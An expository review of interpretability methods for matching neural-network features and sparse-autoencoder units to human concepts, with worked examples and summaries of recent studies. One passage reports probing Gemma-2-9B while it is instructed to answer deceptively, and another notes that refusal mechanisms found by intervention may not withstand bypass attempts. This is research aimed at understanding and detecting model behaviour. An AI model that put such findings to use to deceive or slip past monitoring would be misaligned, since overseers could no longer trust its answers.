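# Formal frameworks for mapping a neural network's internal features onto human concepts

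## What does it mean to map a model's features onto human concepts?

Interpretability research studies how neural networks, which are trained rather than written by hand, arrive at their outputs. Many of its findings take a form like "this part of the network represents wheels". Such a finding maps some arrangement of numbers inside the network onto a concept, a property that people can name and apply to inputs. These mappings can be of several kinds, which need different evidence.

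The simplest way to define a concept C precisely is as the set of inputs it applies to, such as all pictures with wheels. Equivalently, C is a function that returns 1 on those inputs and 0 on the rest. Some researchers use the word more broadly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts any reusable unit of information as a concept, whether or not a person could describe it.

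### Activations and features

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers, each of which takes a list of numbers and returns another. For an input x, h₀ = x, each layer k computes hₖ = fₖ(hₖ₋₁), and the last list is the output y. The list hₖ holds the network's activations at layer k for that input. A language model has one such list per layer for every word or piece of a word in the text. A list of n numbers is also a point in n-dimensional space, and "directions" in a model are directions in that space.

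A feature is a candidate unit of representation inside the model. The oldest candidate is the neuron, which is one of the n numbers. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so they can't be matched to a single concept such as wheels. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to overlap. Barez and colleagues still treat this as a hypothesis, because polysemantic neurons also appear in networks with more neurons than they need.

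Researchers therefore also look at directions. A direction is a vector v, and the projection v·h, a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, measures how strongly the feature is present. This choice is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode concepts as directions or linear subspaces. A subspace spans several directions and suits concepts that need more than one number, such as a position on a map.

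The remaining candidate is a unit of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that researchers train on the activations of the first one. Its encoder turns h into a longer list a, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from that list:

a = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Da + b′

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖a‖₁, the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the units' total activity, so that only a few units are active for any input. In the Top-K variant, the encoder keeps only the k largest values. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that one cannot tell what a unit means from its direction alone. In practice, people interpret a unit by looking at the inputs that activate it, which depend on the unit's row of W, its bias and the activation rule together.

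Definitions of "feature" also differ in how much they assume. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) calls any subspace a feature and leaves it to experiments to determine whether it means anything. Barez and colleagues require that a feature predict its concept and also affect the model's behaviour. The first definition is safer because, under the second, calling something a feature assumes results that should be tested.

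### Two senses of "feature", two directions of mapping

The word "feature" is also used both for parts of a network and for what those parts represent. The philosopher Iwan Williams collected examples in a forum post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* In a 2020 paper on image classifiers by Olah and colleagues, features "are connected by weights", which makes them parts of the network. Elsewhere in the paper, neurons recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of dogs. Philosophers of mind call the internal thing that does the representing the vehicle, and what it represents the content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the two raise different research questions. Whether a language model represents anything about its user is a question about content, while whether it does so with single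 neurons or with directions is a question about vehicles. If "feature" means only the vehicle and "concept" only the content, a mapping is a claim about which vehicles represent which contents.

One can reach that claim by starting with a concept and looking for its feature (where is "wheels"?), or by starting with a feature and looking for its concept (what does this unit mean?). The two searches can give different results, as a small example from Zhang and colleagues shows. Units 1, 2 and 4 are all active on every picture of a tiger, so a search for "tiger" returns all three. But unit 4 is also active on cars, so someone who starts from unit 4 will conclude that it means "tiger or car".

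This happens in real models. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, using tokens labelled by the letters they begin with. For each concept, they took the most selective unit that was active on at least 70% of the concept's tokens, then mapped that unit back to a concept. They got the original concept back in only 0.3% of cases. Many of the misses were close. For example, the unit for words beginning with "b" also covered "getBean" and "listBox", as if it responded to something like "b near the start", so labelling it "begins with b" would still be wrong.

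A good label can also be too broad. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight SAE units whose automatic descriptions scored above 0.9 for interpretability, but none of the new texts a model wrote to activate these units did so. For three of the eight, the new texts may be at fault. The other five suggest that a description can fit the examples that activate a unit even when the unit doesn't respond to most of what the description covers.

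### Probes, causal models and interventions

The standard tool for finding a concept in activations is the probe, a small model trained to predict the concept from the activation vector h. A linear probe computes w·h + b and compares the result with a threshold.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the information a state carries from the format it comes in. The signals leaving the retina, for example, contain enough information to identify an object, since the rest of the brain manages to do it, but extracting the answer takes a great deal of further processing. Probes are kept simple because a powerful one could do that processing itself, and its success would then reflect the probe more than the network. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) addresses this problem by starting with a linear decoder, moving up to larger ones, and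 repeating the exercise with shuffled targets to show how much each decoder can fit without real structure in the data.

Probes provide only observational evidence, so researchers use causal models and interventions to find out what depends on what. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from its causes. Intervening means forcing a variable to some value and seeing what follows. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third, which can be written as the causal model S = x₁ + x₂, y = S + x₃. On the input (1, 2, 3), the causal model gives 6. If we set S to 9, the value it would have on the input (4, 5, 6), and leave everything else unchanged, the causal model gives 9 + 3 = 12.

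An interchange intervention performs the same operation on the network. It runs the network on (1, 2, 3), but replaces the activations where S is supposedly represented with those the network computes there for (4, 5, 6). The later layers then run with these activations in place. If the guess is right, the network should also answer 12. Causal abstraction, the formal theory of when an algorithm correctly describes a network, builds on such comparisons. Cruder interventions include ablation, which removes a feature's contribution to the activations, and steering, which adds to it.

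### Readable, used, playing a role

These tools let us separate three possible meanings of "the network represents wheels." The concept may be readable, meaning that a probe can recover it from the activations. The network may use the concept, meaning that changing what the activations encode about wheels changes what the network goes on to compute. Or the concept may play a stated role, meaning that the computation changes in the way a particular account of that role predicts. Each claim is stronger than the one before. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinctions in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* and criticize researchers for often sliding from one claim to the next.

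A toy network classifies the object in each of four pictures as red or not red. One of its layers has two neurons, h₁ and h₂. The first, h₁, is the sum of two values, "has wheels" and "is red", each of which is 1 if true and 0 if false. The second, h₂, is the value of "is red" alone, and the network's output copies h₂.

| Picture | Activations (h₁, h₂) | Probe for wheels: h₁ − h₂ | Output: h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
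| Red car | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Blue car | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Red ball | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Blue ball | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Neither neuron is a "wheels" neuron. For example, h₁ has the same value for the blue car and the red ball. But a linear probe with weights (1, −1) classifies all four pictures correctly, so wheels can be read perfectly from the two neurons together. Wheels still have no effect on the output, because adding them to an object raises h₁ by 1 but doesn't change h₂, and the output depends only on h₂.

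A careless intervention would hide this. Suppose someone steers the blue car towards "no wheels" by moving its activations along the probe's own weights until the probe gives 0. The activations become (0.5, 0.5) and the output rises from 0 to 0.5, which wrongly suggests that the output depends on wheels. The output rose because the intervention changed the colour signal, since the probe uses the second neuron to cancel the redness in the first. None of the four pictures produces the activations (0.5, 0.5). A proper test would replace the blue car's activations with the blue ball's, which leaves the output at 0.

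Geiger and colleagues built an even simpler example. Their network takes three numbers, i, j and k, and computes i + j, i + j + k, and k in parallel. It then weights these values by 0, 1 and 0 to produce the output. A probe recovers i + j from the first value without error, but that value has no effect on the output.

Trained models also show a gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses, though less cleanly. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, studied a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. A linear probe on an early layer recovered how much of the task remained, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be perfect). When the researchers changed the object named in the instruction, the probe's estimate hardly changed, so it probably relied on the images alone. They then pushed the activations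 along the probe's direction to simulate further progress. Probes on later layers detected no change, and the robot's actions did not shift towards those of a later stage. This rules out only one direction at one layer, and the model could still use progress in some other form.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found that a probe for truth picked up something the model uses, along with a good deal that it uses less. They trained their attention on Gemma-2-9B, a larger Google model, and used an SAE to break the probe's direction into units. The model had to judge statements "True" or "False" under an instruction to answer deceptively. Only about 12% of the units that the probe weighted most were also among those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Ablating these shared units flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many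 were ablated. Ablating units that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random units flipped 1%. On statements not used to rank the units, the gap between shared and probe-only units shrank to 12% against 8.5%.

Even a clear effect on the output does not show what role a concept plays in the computation. Suppose we change the output rule in the four-picture example, so that one network answers 1 if the object is red and has wheels (h₁ = 2), and another answers 1 if it is red or has wheels (h₁ ≥ 1). Deleting the wheels from the activations, by lowering h₁ by 1 for each car, flips exactly one of the four answers in each network, so the flip rate alone cannot distinguish "and" from "or". The red car's answer flips in the first network and the blue car's in the second, but noticing this difference requires a hypothesis that predicts what should happen to each picture.

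The truth experiment is similarly ambiguous. In one run on 800 statements, ablating the shared units changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". One would expect this if the units carry evidence of truth, but one would expect roughly the same result if they merely make the word "True" more likely.

Networks can also compensate for ablated components. Hu and colleagues cite work in which later components partly made up for the ablated ones, by an amount that varied with the input, so the measured effect combines the loss of the component with the rest of the network's response. Joshi and colleagues explain the limits of what experiments can show about refusal, where a chatbot declines harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, then refusal can be decoded from that layer. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses,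 then the intervention works under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that it will withstand new attempts to bypass it.

We can partly choose which of the claims deserves the word "represents". *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports a condition from Freiesleben that is met if a part of the model becomes active when instances of the concept appear. Harding's criterion, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, also requires the system to use the information for its task. Baker and colleagues decline to rank such notions because the notions serve different projects. This seems right, but some projects need a stronger notion than others. Bhardwaj and colleagues needed only a readable signal to turn their progress probe into a detector of stalled robots that was competitive with existing methods.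 Changing or explaining a model's behaviour requires more than a readable signal.

Researchers have made the idea of a mapping precise in several ways, and each comes with its own test.

| Kind of mapping | What is mapped to what | What counts as a test |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of inputs | The inputs a concept applies to ↔ the inputs that activate a feature | How closely the two sets agree |
| Directions | A concept → a direction or subspace of activation space | Projection recovers the concept; movement along the direction changes the output accordingly |
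| Shared variables | A person's word → a variable in the model | A change in the property changes that variable and leaves the others alone |
| Logical semantics | Concept names in a formula → measures of their strength in an input | A proof that the formula holds, or an input that breaks it |
| Relations without labels | A concept → whatever in the activations obeys the relations it must satisfy | The relations hold, and the result matches the concept on labelled cases |
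| Causal abstraction | The variables of an algorithm → parts of the activations | Interchange interventions give the outputs the algorithm predicts |
| Step-by-step translation | Activations ↔ human-readable symbols, layer by layer | Each symbolic step agrees with what the layer computes |

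## When does a feature pick out the same inputs as a concept?

The simplest kind of mapping compares the set of inputs a concept applies to with the set of inputs that activate a feature. This approach is older than SAEs. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau and colleagues started from concepts that people had already labelled and looked for the features of vision networks that aligned with them. Zhang and colleagues turn the idea into a theory of SAEs, with definitions of a match and theorems about which concepts a feature can match.

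Treating a concept as a set of instances suits SAEs, because people already interpret SAE units by the inputs that activate them. Some philosophers would object to this treatment because they think a concept exists apart from its instances.

Each input gives a point h in activation space, so a set of inputs has a shape there. A ReLU unit is active when its score, zᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ, is positive, so it is active at every point on one side of a flat boundary. For a group of units M, the set θ_M contains the inputs on which all the units are active.

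### Detection, separation and approximation

Zhang and colleagues define three kinds of match. A group detects C if all of its units are active on every input in C, apart from inputs of probability zero:

μ(C \ θ_M) = 0

Here μ measures how common inputs are in the data. Detection doesn't count false alarms, so a unit that is active on every input detects every concept.

Separation also rules out false alarms. Within the data, θ_M and C must be the same set. If they differ, the error is the share of inputs on which they disagree:

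e_sep = μ(C \ θ_M) + μ(θ_M \ C)

Most experiments report the F1 score instead, which weighs the same disagreements against the sizes of the two sets:

F1 = 2μ(C ∩ θ_M) / (μ(C) + μ(θ_M)) = 1 − e_sep / (μ(C) + μ(θ_M))

A perfect match gets the best possible score on both error and F1, but the two measures can rank imperfect matches differently. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures show wheels. One unit is active on 50 pictures, all of them with wheels, so its error is 5% and its F1 is 0.67. Another is active on all 100 pictures with wheels and on 60 others. Its error is worse, at 6%, but its F1 is better, at 0.77.

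Approximation extends the comparison to all of activation space, including points that no input in the data produces. The error has the same form, but its measure ν can give weight to these empty regions. A unit might separate cars from balls perfectly and still be active across a large empty region. If bicycles later produce activations there, the unit will be active on them too.

### Which concepts can ReLU units separate?

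Suppose a layer has one neuron, so that each activation h is a point on a line. A concept applies to the inputs at −1 and 1 but not to the input at 0. If a unit with score wh + b is active at both −1 and 1, then −w + b > 0 and w + b > 0. Adding the inequalities gives b > 0, and b is the unit's score at 0, so the unit is also active there and doesn't match the concept. A larger group can't match it either, because every unit in the group must be active at −1 and 1 and is therefore active at 0.

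The general rule uses the convex hull of C, Conv(C), which is the smallest region that contains C and every straight line between its points. In the example, it is the interval from −1 to 1. Let D be the inputs in the data that are not in C. Zhang and colleagues prove that a finite group of ReLU units can separate C exactly when

Conv(C) ∩ cl(D) = ∅

and that a single unit can do so exactly when

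Conv(C) ∩ cl(Conv(D)) = ∅

The operation cl adds a set's limit points, which changes nothing when the data are finite. The proof for groups has two directions. If every non-example lies outside the hull of C, a flat boundary separates each one from C, and finitely many such boundaries exclude them all. Conversely, any region that contains C and has only flat boundaries of this kind also contains the hull of C, so it can't exclude a non-example inside the hull.

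A group of units can pick out a concept that no single unit can. If we swap the roles in the example, so that the concept applies at 0 but not at −1 or 1, no single unit can separate 0 from the other two inputs, because 0 lies between them. Two units with scores h + ½ and ½ − h can do it together, because 0 is the only input where both are active. Each unit is also active at one of the other inputs, so either alone would look polysemantic.

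These limits don't apply to Top-K SAEs, because whether a unit is active also depends on the other units' scores. For example, if three units have scores 1, 2 + 2h and 2 − 2h, and the SAE keeps the top two, the first unit is active at h = −1 and h = 1 but not at h = 0. It therefore separates the concept that no group of ReLU units could.

A finite group of ReLU units can approximate C as closely as one likes only if C is convex, apart from differences that have zero weight under ν. For a smooth convex region in r dimensions, m units can bring the error below a constant times m^(−2/(r−1)). Halving this bound takes twice as many units in three dimensions and 1,024 times as many in 21 dimensions.

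The number of units imposes another limit. If each concept needs its own group of at most q units out of d, the number of concepts can't exceed

(d choose 1) + (d choose 2) + … + (d choose q)

With 1,000 units and at most two per concept, there are 1,000 + 499,500 = 500,500 possible groups of units, compared with 1,000 if each concept gets its own unit. This is an upper limit on how many different sets of inputs the groups can pick out, because two groups may be active on exactly the same inputs, or a group may never be active.

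### From concepts to units and back

The theorems establish which concepts some set of units could separate. Zhang and colleagues use formal concept analysis to find out what the units of a trained SAE actually distinguish. This branch of mathematics studies tables of objects and their attributes. Hirth and Hanika (2022), in *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks*, had already applied it to the last hidden layers of image classifiers. They had to choose a threshold above which a neuron counts as having the attribute, and found that a good choice depends on the network and the task. Choosing a threshold is easier for SAEs because most of their units are exactly zero on most inputs.

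The table below shows how an invented SAE with three units responds to the four pictures from the previous section. A dot means the unit is active.

| Picture | Unit a | Unit b | Unit c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | • | • | • |
| Blue car | • | • | |
| Red ball | • | | • |
| Blue ball | | • | |

The analysis uses two maps, f and g. Given a set of inputs, f returns the units active on all of them. Given a set of units, g returns the inputs that activate all of them. For "has wheels", f returns units a and b, and applying g to those units returns the red car and the blue car, the same inputs that the concept picks out.

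The two maps form what mathematicians call a Galois connection. For any set of inputs A and any set of units M,

A ⊆ g(M) exactly when M ⊆ f(A)

Both sides mean that every unit in M is active on every input in A. Therefore, g(f(C)) is the smallest set containing C that the available units can mark out by being active together. The closure test checks whether this set is C itself.

"Has wheels" passes, although neither a nor b has that meaning alone. "Is red" passes too. "Is blue" fails because b, the only unit active on both blue pictures, is also active on the red car. "Is a ball" fails because no unit is active on both ball pictures, so f returns the empty set, which g maps to all four pictures. The SAE's activations still distinguish the balls, which are exactly the pictures on which a and b are not both active. The test misses this because it only considers which units are active, not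 which are inactive.

A set that passes the test, paired with its units, is a formal concept. The table contains six of them, and ordering them by inclusion gives the concept lattice. The set of all four pictures is at the top, and the set containing only the red car is at the bottom. "Has wheels" lies below the sets for a and b, while "is red" lies below only the set for a.

Whether a unit is polysemantic depends on the vocabulary used to describe it. Unit a is active on everything except the blue ball. It looks polysemantic in a vocabulary of colours and shapes, where it means "red or has wheels", but it would have a single meaning if the vocabulary had a word for that set. Zhang and colleagues mention a neuron in the vision network InceptionV1 that is active on both cats and cars, which Cammarata interprets as a detector of a shape they share. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful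 Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) found an SAE unit that covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. The SAE was trained on CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with text, and two of the three are called "pool" in English.

One can invent a name for any list of inputs, so having a name doesn't make a unit meaningful. The name is useful only if it helps someone predict which new inputs will activate the unit.

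### Splitting and absorption

Set notation also gives an exact definition of feature splitting, a common complaint about SAEs. A larger SAE has several narrow units where a smaller one had a single broad unit. The sets of inputs that activate the narrow units overlap little, and together they roughly cover the set that activates the broad unit.

Feature absorption can occur when one concept falls within another, as "begins with st" falls within "begins with s". The unit for "begins with s" should be active on all the st words, but on some of them only a more specific unit is active. Training encourages this because activations are less sparse when both units are active.

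Zhang and colleagues looked for absorption in the Gemma-2-2B SAEs whose first-letter units the previous section described. In one SAE, the unit for "s" was inactive on 682 test tokens that begin with s. On 306 of these, a unit for the letters "st" had absorbed the letter. But the "st" unit was also active on tokens such as "estanding", and only 56% of its tokens began with s. None of the 7,067 absorbing units they found was active only on tokens beginning with the letter it absorbed. In these SAEs, then, absorption happened between concepts that only partly overlap, although it is usually described as a narrow concept taking over part of a broader one.

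How the units relate also depends on how sparse the SAE is. In a Top-K SAE with 65,000 units that kept 40 active per token, the unit for a letter was active 41% of the time when a more specific unit was. This rose to 91% in an SAE that kept 160 and 99% in one that kept 640. At 640, the average letter unit was active on at least half the tokens of about nine letters. The relation looks like absorption at 40, a hierarchy at 160 and polysemanticity at 640, so a claim that SAEs do or don't learn hierarchies means little unless it specifies the sparsity.

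Nested human concepts rarely map to nested units. Zhang and colleagues took 58,104 cases of one human concept inside another, counting each pair once per SAE, and mapped both concepts to their most selective units. The units were nested in the same way in 0.8% of cases. In 39%, both concepts mapped to the same unit or to units that respond to nearly the same set of inputs. In 29%, neither unit's set of inputs contained the other's. In one SAE, for example, "tw" mapped to the unit for "w" rather than the one for "t", because the "w" unit responds to a w near the start of a word and is the more selective of the two.

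Checking only which units are active misses some absorption. Grandien and colleagues describe a "soft" form, in which the broad and narrow units are both active, but the broad one tends to respond more weakly when the narrow one responds more strongly. They found it in SAEs trained on three vision encoders. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested representations from coarse to fine, reduced ordinary absorption but remained prone to the soft form. Units in two SAEs can therefore activate on the same inputs but differ in how well their strength tracks the strength of the concept.

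### How well do trained units match?

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on artificial two-dimensional points, photographs in ten classes from Imagenette, and sentences from Yelp reviews with one to five stars. They ranked the units by F1 for a concept and then formed groups from the highest-scoring units.

The results on artificial data matched the theorems. For a cluster at the edge of the data, one ReLU unit reached an F1 of 1. For a cluster surrounded by others, the best ReLU unit in one SAE reached 0.405, but a group of seven reached 0.887. In a Top-K SAE, using three units raised the score from 0.441 to 0.958. These figures come from the best of ten training runs, which is appropriate for testing a theory about what is possible but overstates what a typical run achieves.

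The gains on real data varied. Five ReLU units raised the F1 for tench, a kind of fish, from 0.446 to 0.768, but three units raised the F1 for one-star sentences only slightly, from 0.541 to 0.590. The labels may partly explain the smaller gain, since each sentence is given the rating of its whole review, and an angry review can contain neutral sentences.

For the photographs, the concepts' geometry is probably not the main obstacle, because a linear classifier on the original embeddings reached an F1 of about 0.998. The best groups of Top-K units reached 0.897, and the best groups of ReLU units reached 0.752. The comparison favours the classifier, which learned from the labels and was scored on the same images. Still, the results suggest that good boundaries exist and that the SAEs didn't learn them.

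Grouping units helped ReLU SAEs most. For 13 of the 15 concepts in Imagenette and Yelp, the best ReLU score came from more than one unit. But when Top-K SAEs were included, a single Top-K unit gave the best score for 12 of the 15. Competition between units can give one unit a complicated boundary, as in the example on the line, so a unit with a simple label may depend on many others.

A good match also doesn't show that the SAE learned the concept itself. When the researchers left tench out of the training data, the best group of Top-K units still detected it with an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.98 for a single unit when tench was included. Units learned from other classes happened to form a fairly good tench detector when combined.

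The measured match also depends on the test inputs. In the Gemma SAEs, only 5% of the letter units matched their letter closely. The most common mismatch was a unit that covered almost all of its letter's tokens, but whose full set was 2.7 times as large as the letter's. A written rule for the "b" unit scored 0.93 on a held-out sample of tokens but 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The sample contained fixed numbers of matching and non-matching tokens, so overly broad descriptions scored too well on it.

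### Matching units to annotated images

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) scores vision SAEs on two human-annotated photo datasets. CUB contains birds annotated with 312 attributes, such as breast pattern, and COCO contains everyday scenes annotated with 80 kinds of object. For each annotation, the simplest method picks the unit with the highest F1.

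Their other method builds a small group of units. It first picks the unit that best matches the annotated images, giving more weight to avoiding false alarms than to covering every example. It then sets aside the examples this unit covers and looks for a unit that matches the rest. It stops when the group's F1 no longer improves or, in the main experiments, when the group has three units.

These groups count as active if any of their units is active, whereas those of Zhang and colleagues require all units to be active. This rule easily captures the concept at −1 and 1, with one unit for each end. It also suits a concept that has split into kinds, such as "has wheels", covered by a unit for cars and a unit for bicycles. It doesn't suit a concept that combines properties. Klotz and colleagues motivate their method with a "striped belly" split between a unit for stripes and a unit for bellies,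 but picking out striped bellies requires both units to be active. Their rule would also accept a striped wing, because the unit for stripes is enough to activate the group.

The groups matched the annotations better than single units for all four kinds of SAE tested. For a Matryoshka SAE with 2,048 units trained on COCO, a group of up to ten units chosen to complement each other scored 0.40 above the baseline, while a group of the ten best individual units scored 0.16. On CUB, all the SAEs scored well below a linear probe on the original embeddings.

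Larger dictionaries are more likely to match a concept by chance. Subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, with random weights, corrects for this. Trained SAEs have clearly higher F1 than untrained ones. Some established interpretability scores were not clearly higher for trained SAEs, and one was higher for the untrained SAE.

A harder baseline is an SAE that is only partly trained. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) studied embeddings of satellite images. They fixed the decoder's directions at random and trained only the encoder. In this SAE, 89% of the units aligned with at most one of 20 groups of concepts, such as water or cropland. The figure for the fully trained SAE was 88%, so a high figure on this measure doesn't show that training the decoder helped.

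Sparsity explains both numbers. To count as aligned, a unit that is usually zero had to be active on at least 30% of a group's pixels, or of the pixels outside the group. The average unit was active on only 1.6% of all pixels, so most units aligned with nothing, including 80% of those in the trained SAE. Training the decoder did improve the reconstruction, leaving 2.7% of the variance unexplained instead of 22%. Benson and colleagues cite similar findings for language models. The F1 score of Klotz and colleagues avoids this problem because a unit that matches nothing scores badly, but a random SAE is still a weaker baseline than one with a trained encoder.

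### What if two concepts apply to the same inputs?

None of these comparisons can distinguish two concepts that apply to the same inputs in the dataset. If we remove the blue car and the red ball from the four pictures, "has wheels" and "is red" both apply only to the red car. Each unit then gets the same score for both concepts, even if we add more copies of the remaining pictures.

Considering points beyond the data, as approximation does, is of limited help because a point in an empty part of activation space has no corresponding picture, so nobody can say whether it has wheels. In their tests on real embeddings, Zhang and colleagues generated points outside the region spanned by the data and counted them as non-examples of every concept. These tests can show that a unit's set is too large, but not whether the unit is about wheels or redness.

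A picture of a blue car would help. Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures meant to differ in one attribute. In one set, they changed an attribute of a bird, such as its breast from solid to spotted. In the other, they removed an object from a scene. After checks, they kept 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs.

They then tested whether the units they had matched to an attribute responded to the edit. The response δ to an edit is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if nothing changes. The final score is

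average δ for added attributes − average δ for removed attributes

A perfect score is 2 for the birds, where an edit replaces one attribute with another, and 1 for the scenes, where an edit only removes an object. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero.

The edited pictures showed differences that F1 did not. For Top-K SAEs on the bird data, the F1 match kept improving up to 2,048 units, while the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Across all the SAEs trained on scenes, the F1 match was almost unrelated to the response to edits for groups of units, and negatively related for single units. A larger dictionary seems to contain more units that match an annotation by chance. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, though with DINOv2, another vision encoder, the decline was milder and Matryoshka SAEs responded best to bird edits at the largest sizes.

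One of their examples shows why such a test is needed. The four pictures that most strongly activated the best unit for "sports ball" all showed tennis, and one had no visible ball. Balls and tennis often appear together, so a unit for tennis can have a fairly high F1 for "sports ball". Removing the ball from a picture of a tennis match separates the two concepts.

However, the edits are imperfect. In a blind review of bird pairs that had passed the automatic check, people rejected 10.7%. Groups matched to attributes that an edit was supposed to leave alone also switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but each picture has many such attributes, so a typical edit may switch several unrelated groups. The averages also don't show whether the edits changed too much or the units respond to more than their labels suggest.

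Even perfect edits to the inputs cannot distinguish two concepts that always apply to the same inputs. For example, a unit for "has three sides" and a unit for "has three corners" would be active on the same polygons in every possible picture. To tell which of the two concepts a network represents, one would have to examine how it computes its answer.

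## What does it mean for a concept to be a direction in activation space?

Mapping a concept to a direction is a claim about how activations differ when the concept applies. If "has wheels" is a direction, then adding wheels to a picture moves its activations along roughly the same vector, whatever else the picture shows. Mapping the concept to a set of inputs specifies only where it applies.

The idea became popular through word vectors, the lists of numbers that a network learns for each word. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that the vectors obey rules such as

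king − queen ≈ man − woman

Such rules were less reliable than the famous example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that one set of word vectors solved 75% of the puzzles in an analogy test but under 30% in a larger test called BATS.

The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea from words to everything a network represents. In the strong version, every concept a network uses is a direction, so a single counterexample refutes it. The weak version, that at least some concepts are directions, is almost impossible to refute because any concept that fails can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend testing one concept at a time, in a named model, layer and dataset, and stating whether the claim is that the concept can be read from the activations or that the network uses it.

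Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend heavily on the choice of concept. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes for black and white pieces were only 62–75% accurate, but probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. The first probes tested for the wrong concept, so their low accuracy was not evidence against a linear representation.

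### Reading a concept and changing it

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separate three things that people mean by a linear representation:

- Subspace: pairs of inputs or words that differ only in the concept differ by vectors along one line.
- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept.
- Intervention: adding a vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

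All three hold for wheels in the four-picture network from the first section, but not with the same vector. Adding wheels raises only the first neuron, which moves the activations by (1, 0), while the probe for wheels has weights (1, −1). Steering along the probe's weights went wrong earlier because it also changed the second neuron, which adding wheels does not do.

The two vectors also respond differently to a change of units. Suppose we multiply the first neuron's activation by 10 and divide every later weight applied to it by 10. The network's outputs stay the same, but the vector that adds wheels is now (10, 0) and the probe is (0.1, −1). Their cosine, which measures how closely two directions agree, falls from 0.71 to 0.10. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) concludes that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of mathematical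 object, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. To convert one into the other, we need an inner product, a rule that fixes lengths and angles.

### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues found a way to choose that rule for the last layer of a language model. At this layer, the model turns a text x into activations h, and each word y in its vocabulary has an output vector u(y). The probability of the next word is

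P(y | x) ∝ exp(h · u(y))

They define a concept by pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as king/queen and man/woman for male → female. The concept has an output-side direction d if the differences u(queen) − u(king), u(woman) − u(man) and so on are all positive multiples of d. Such a d is automatically a probe. If the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are

h · u(queen) − h · u(king) = α (h · d)

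where α is a positive number that depends on the pair.

The input-side direction s comes from pairs of texts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Switching from one text to the other changes the odds of the concept, but not of any other concept that can vary independently of it. Adding s to h makes "queen" more likely relative to "king", but doesn't make "King" more likely relative to "king", because s · d is positive when d is the direction for the same concept and zero when d is the direction for capitalisation.

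Training doesn't settle the angles between these directions. One can stretch or skew all the word vectors and apply the opposite change to h, and every probability stays the same. Park and colleagues therefore add a requirement of their own, that concepts which can vary independently should be at right angles. English → French and male → female can vary independently, for example, whereas English → French and English → Russian can't. An inner product that meets this requirement is a causal inner product. It can be written as

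⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀKb

for some matrix K. If there are enough independent concepts to span the space, K also turns each output-side direction into the matching input-side one, s = Kd.

The four-picture network shows why this works. Its probes for wheels and redness are (1, −1) and (0, 1), which are not perpendicular under the ordinary inner product, although the two properties vary independently. They become perpendicular if we use the inner product defined by the matrix K with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying the wheels probe by K gives (1, 0), the vector that adds wheels.

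For a real model, Park and colleagues estimate K as the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors. This assumes that the values of independent concepts are uncorrelated for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. For example, learning that a word is French reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption leaves one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues set these numbers to 1 and say they have no principled reason to prefer that choice.

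They tested the theory on the 2023 language model LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts: 22 from BATS, a set of word analogies, such as verb forms and country → capital; four pairs of languages; and common → rare words. For each pair of words, they computed the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the held-out pair pointed the same way. For every concept except thing → part, the held-out pairs aligned with the direction much better than random pairs did. The French → Spanish direction also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text, but the male → female direction didn't. When they added the male → female vector to the activations for "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

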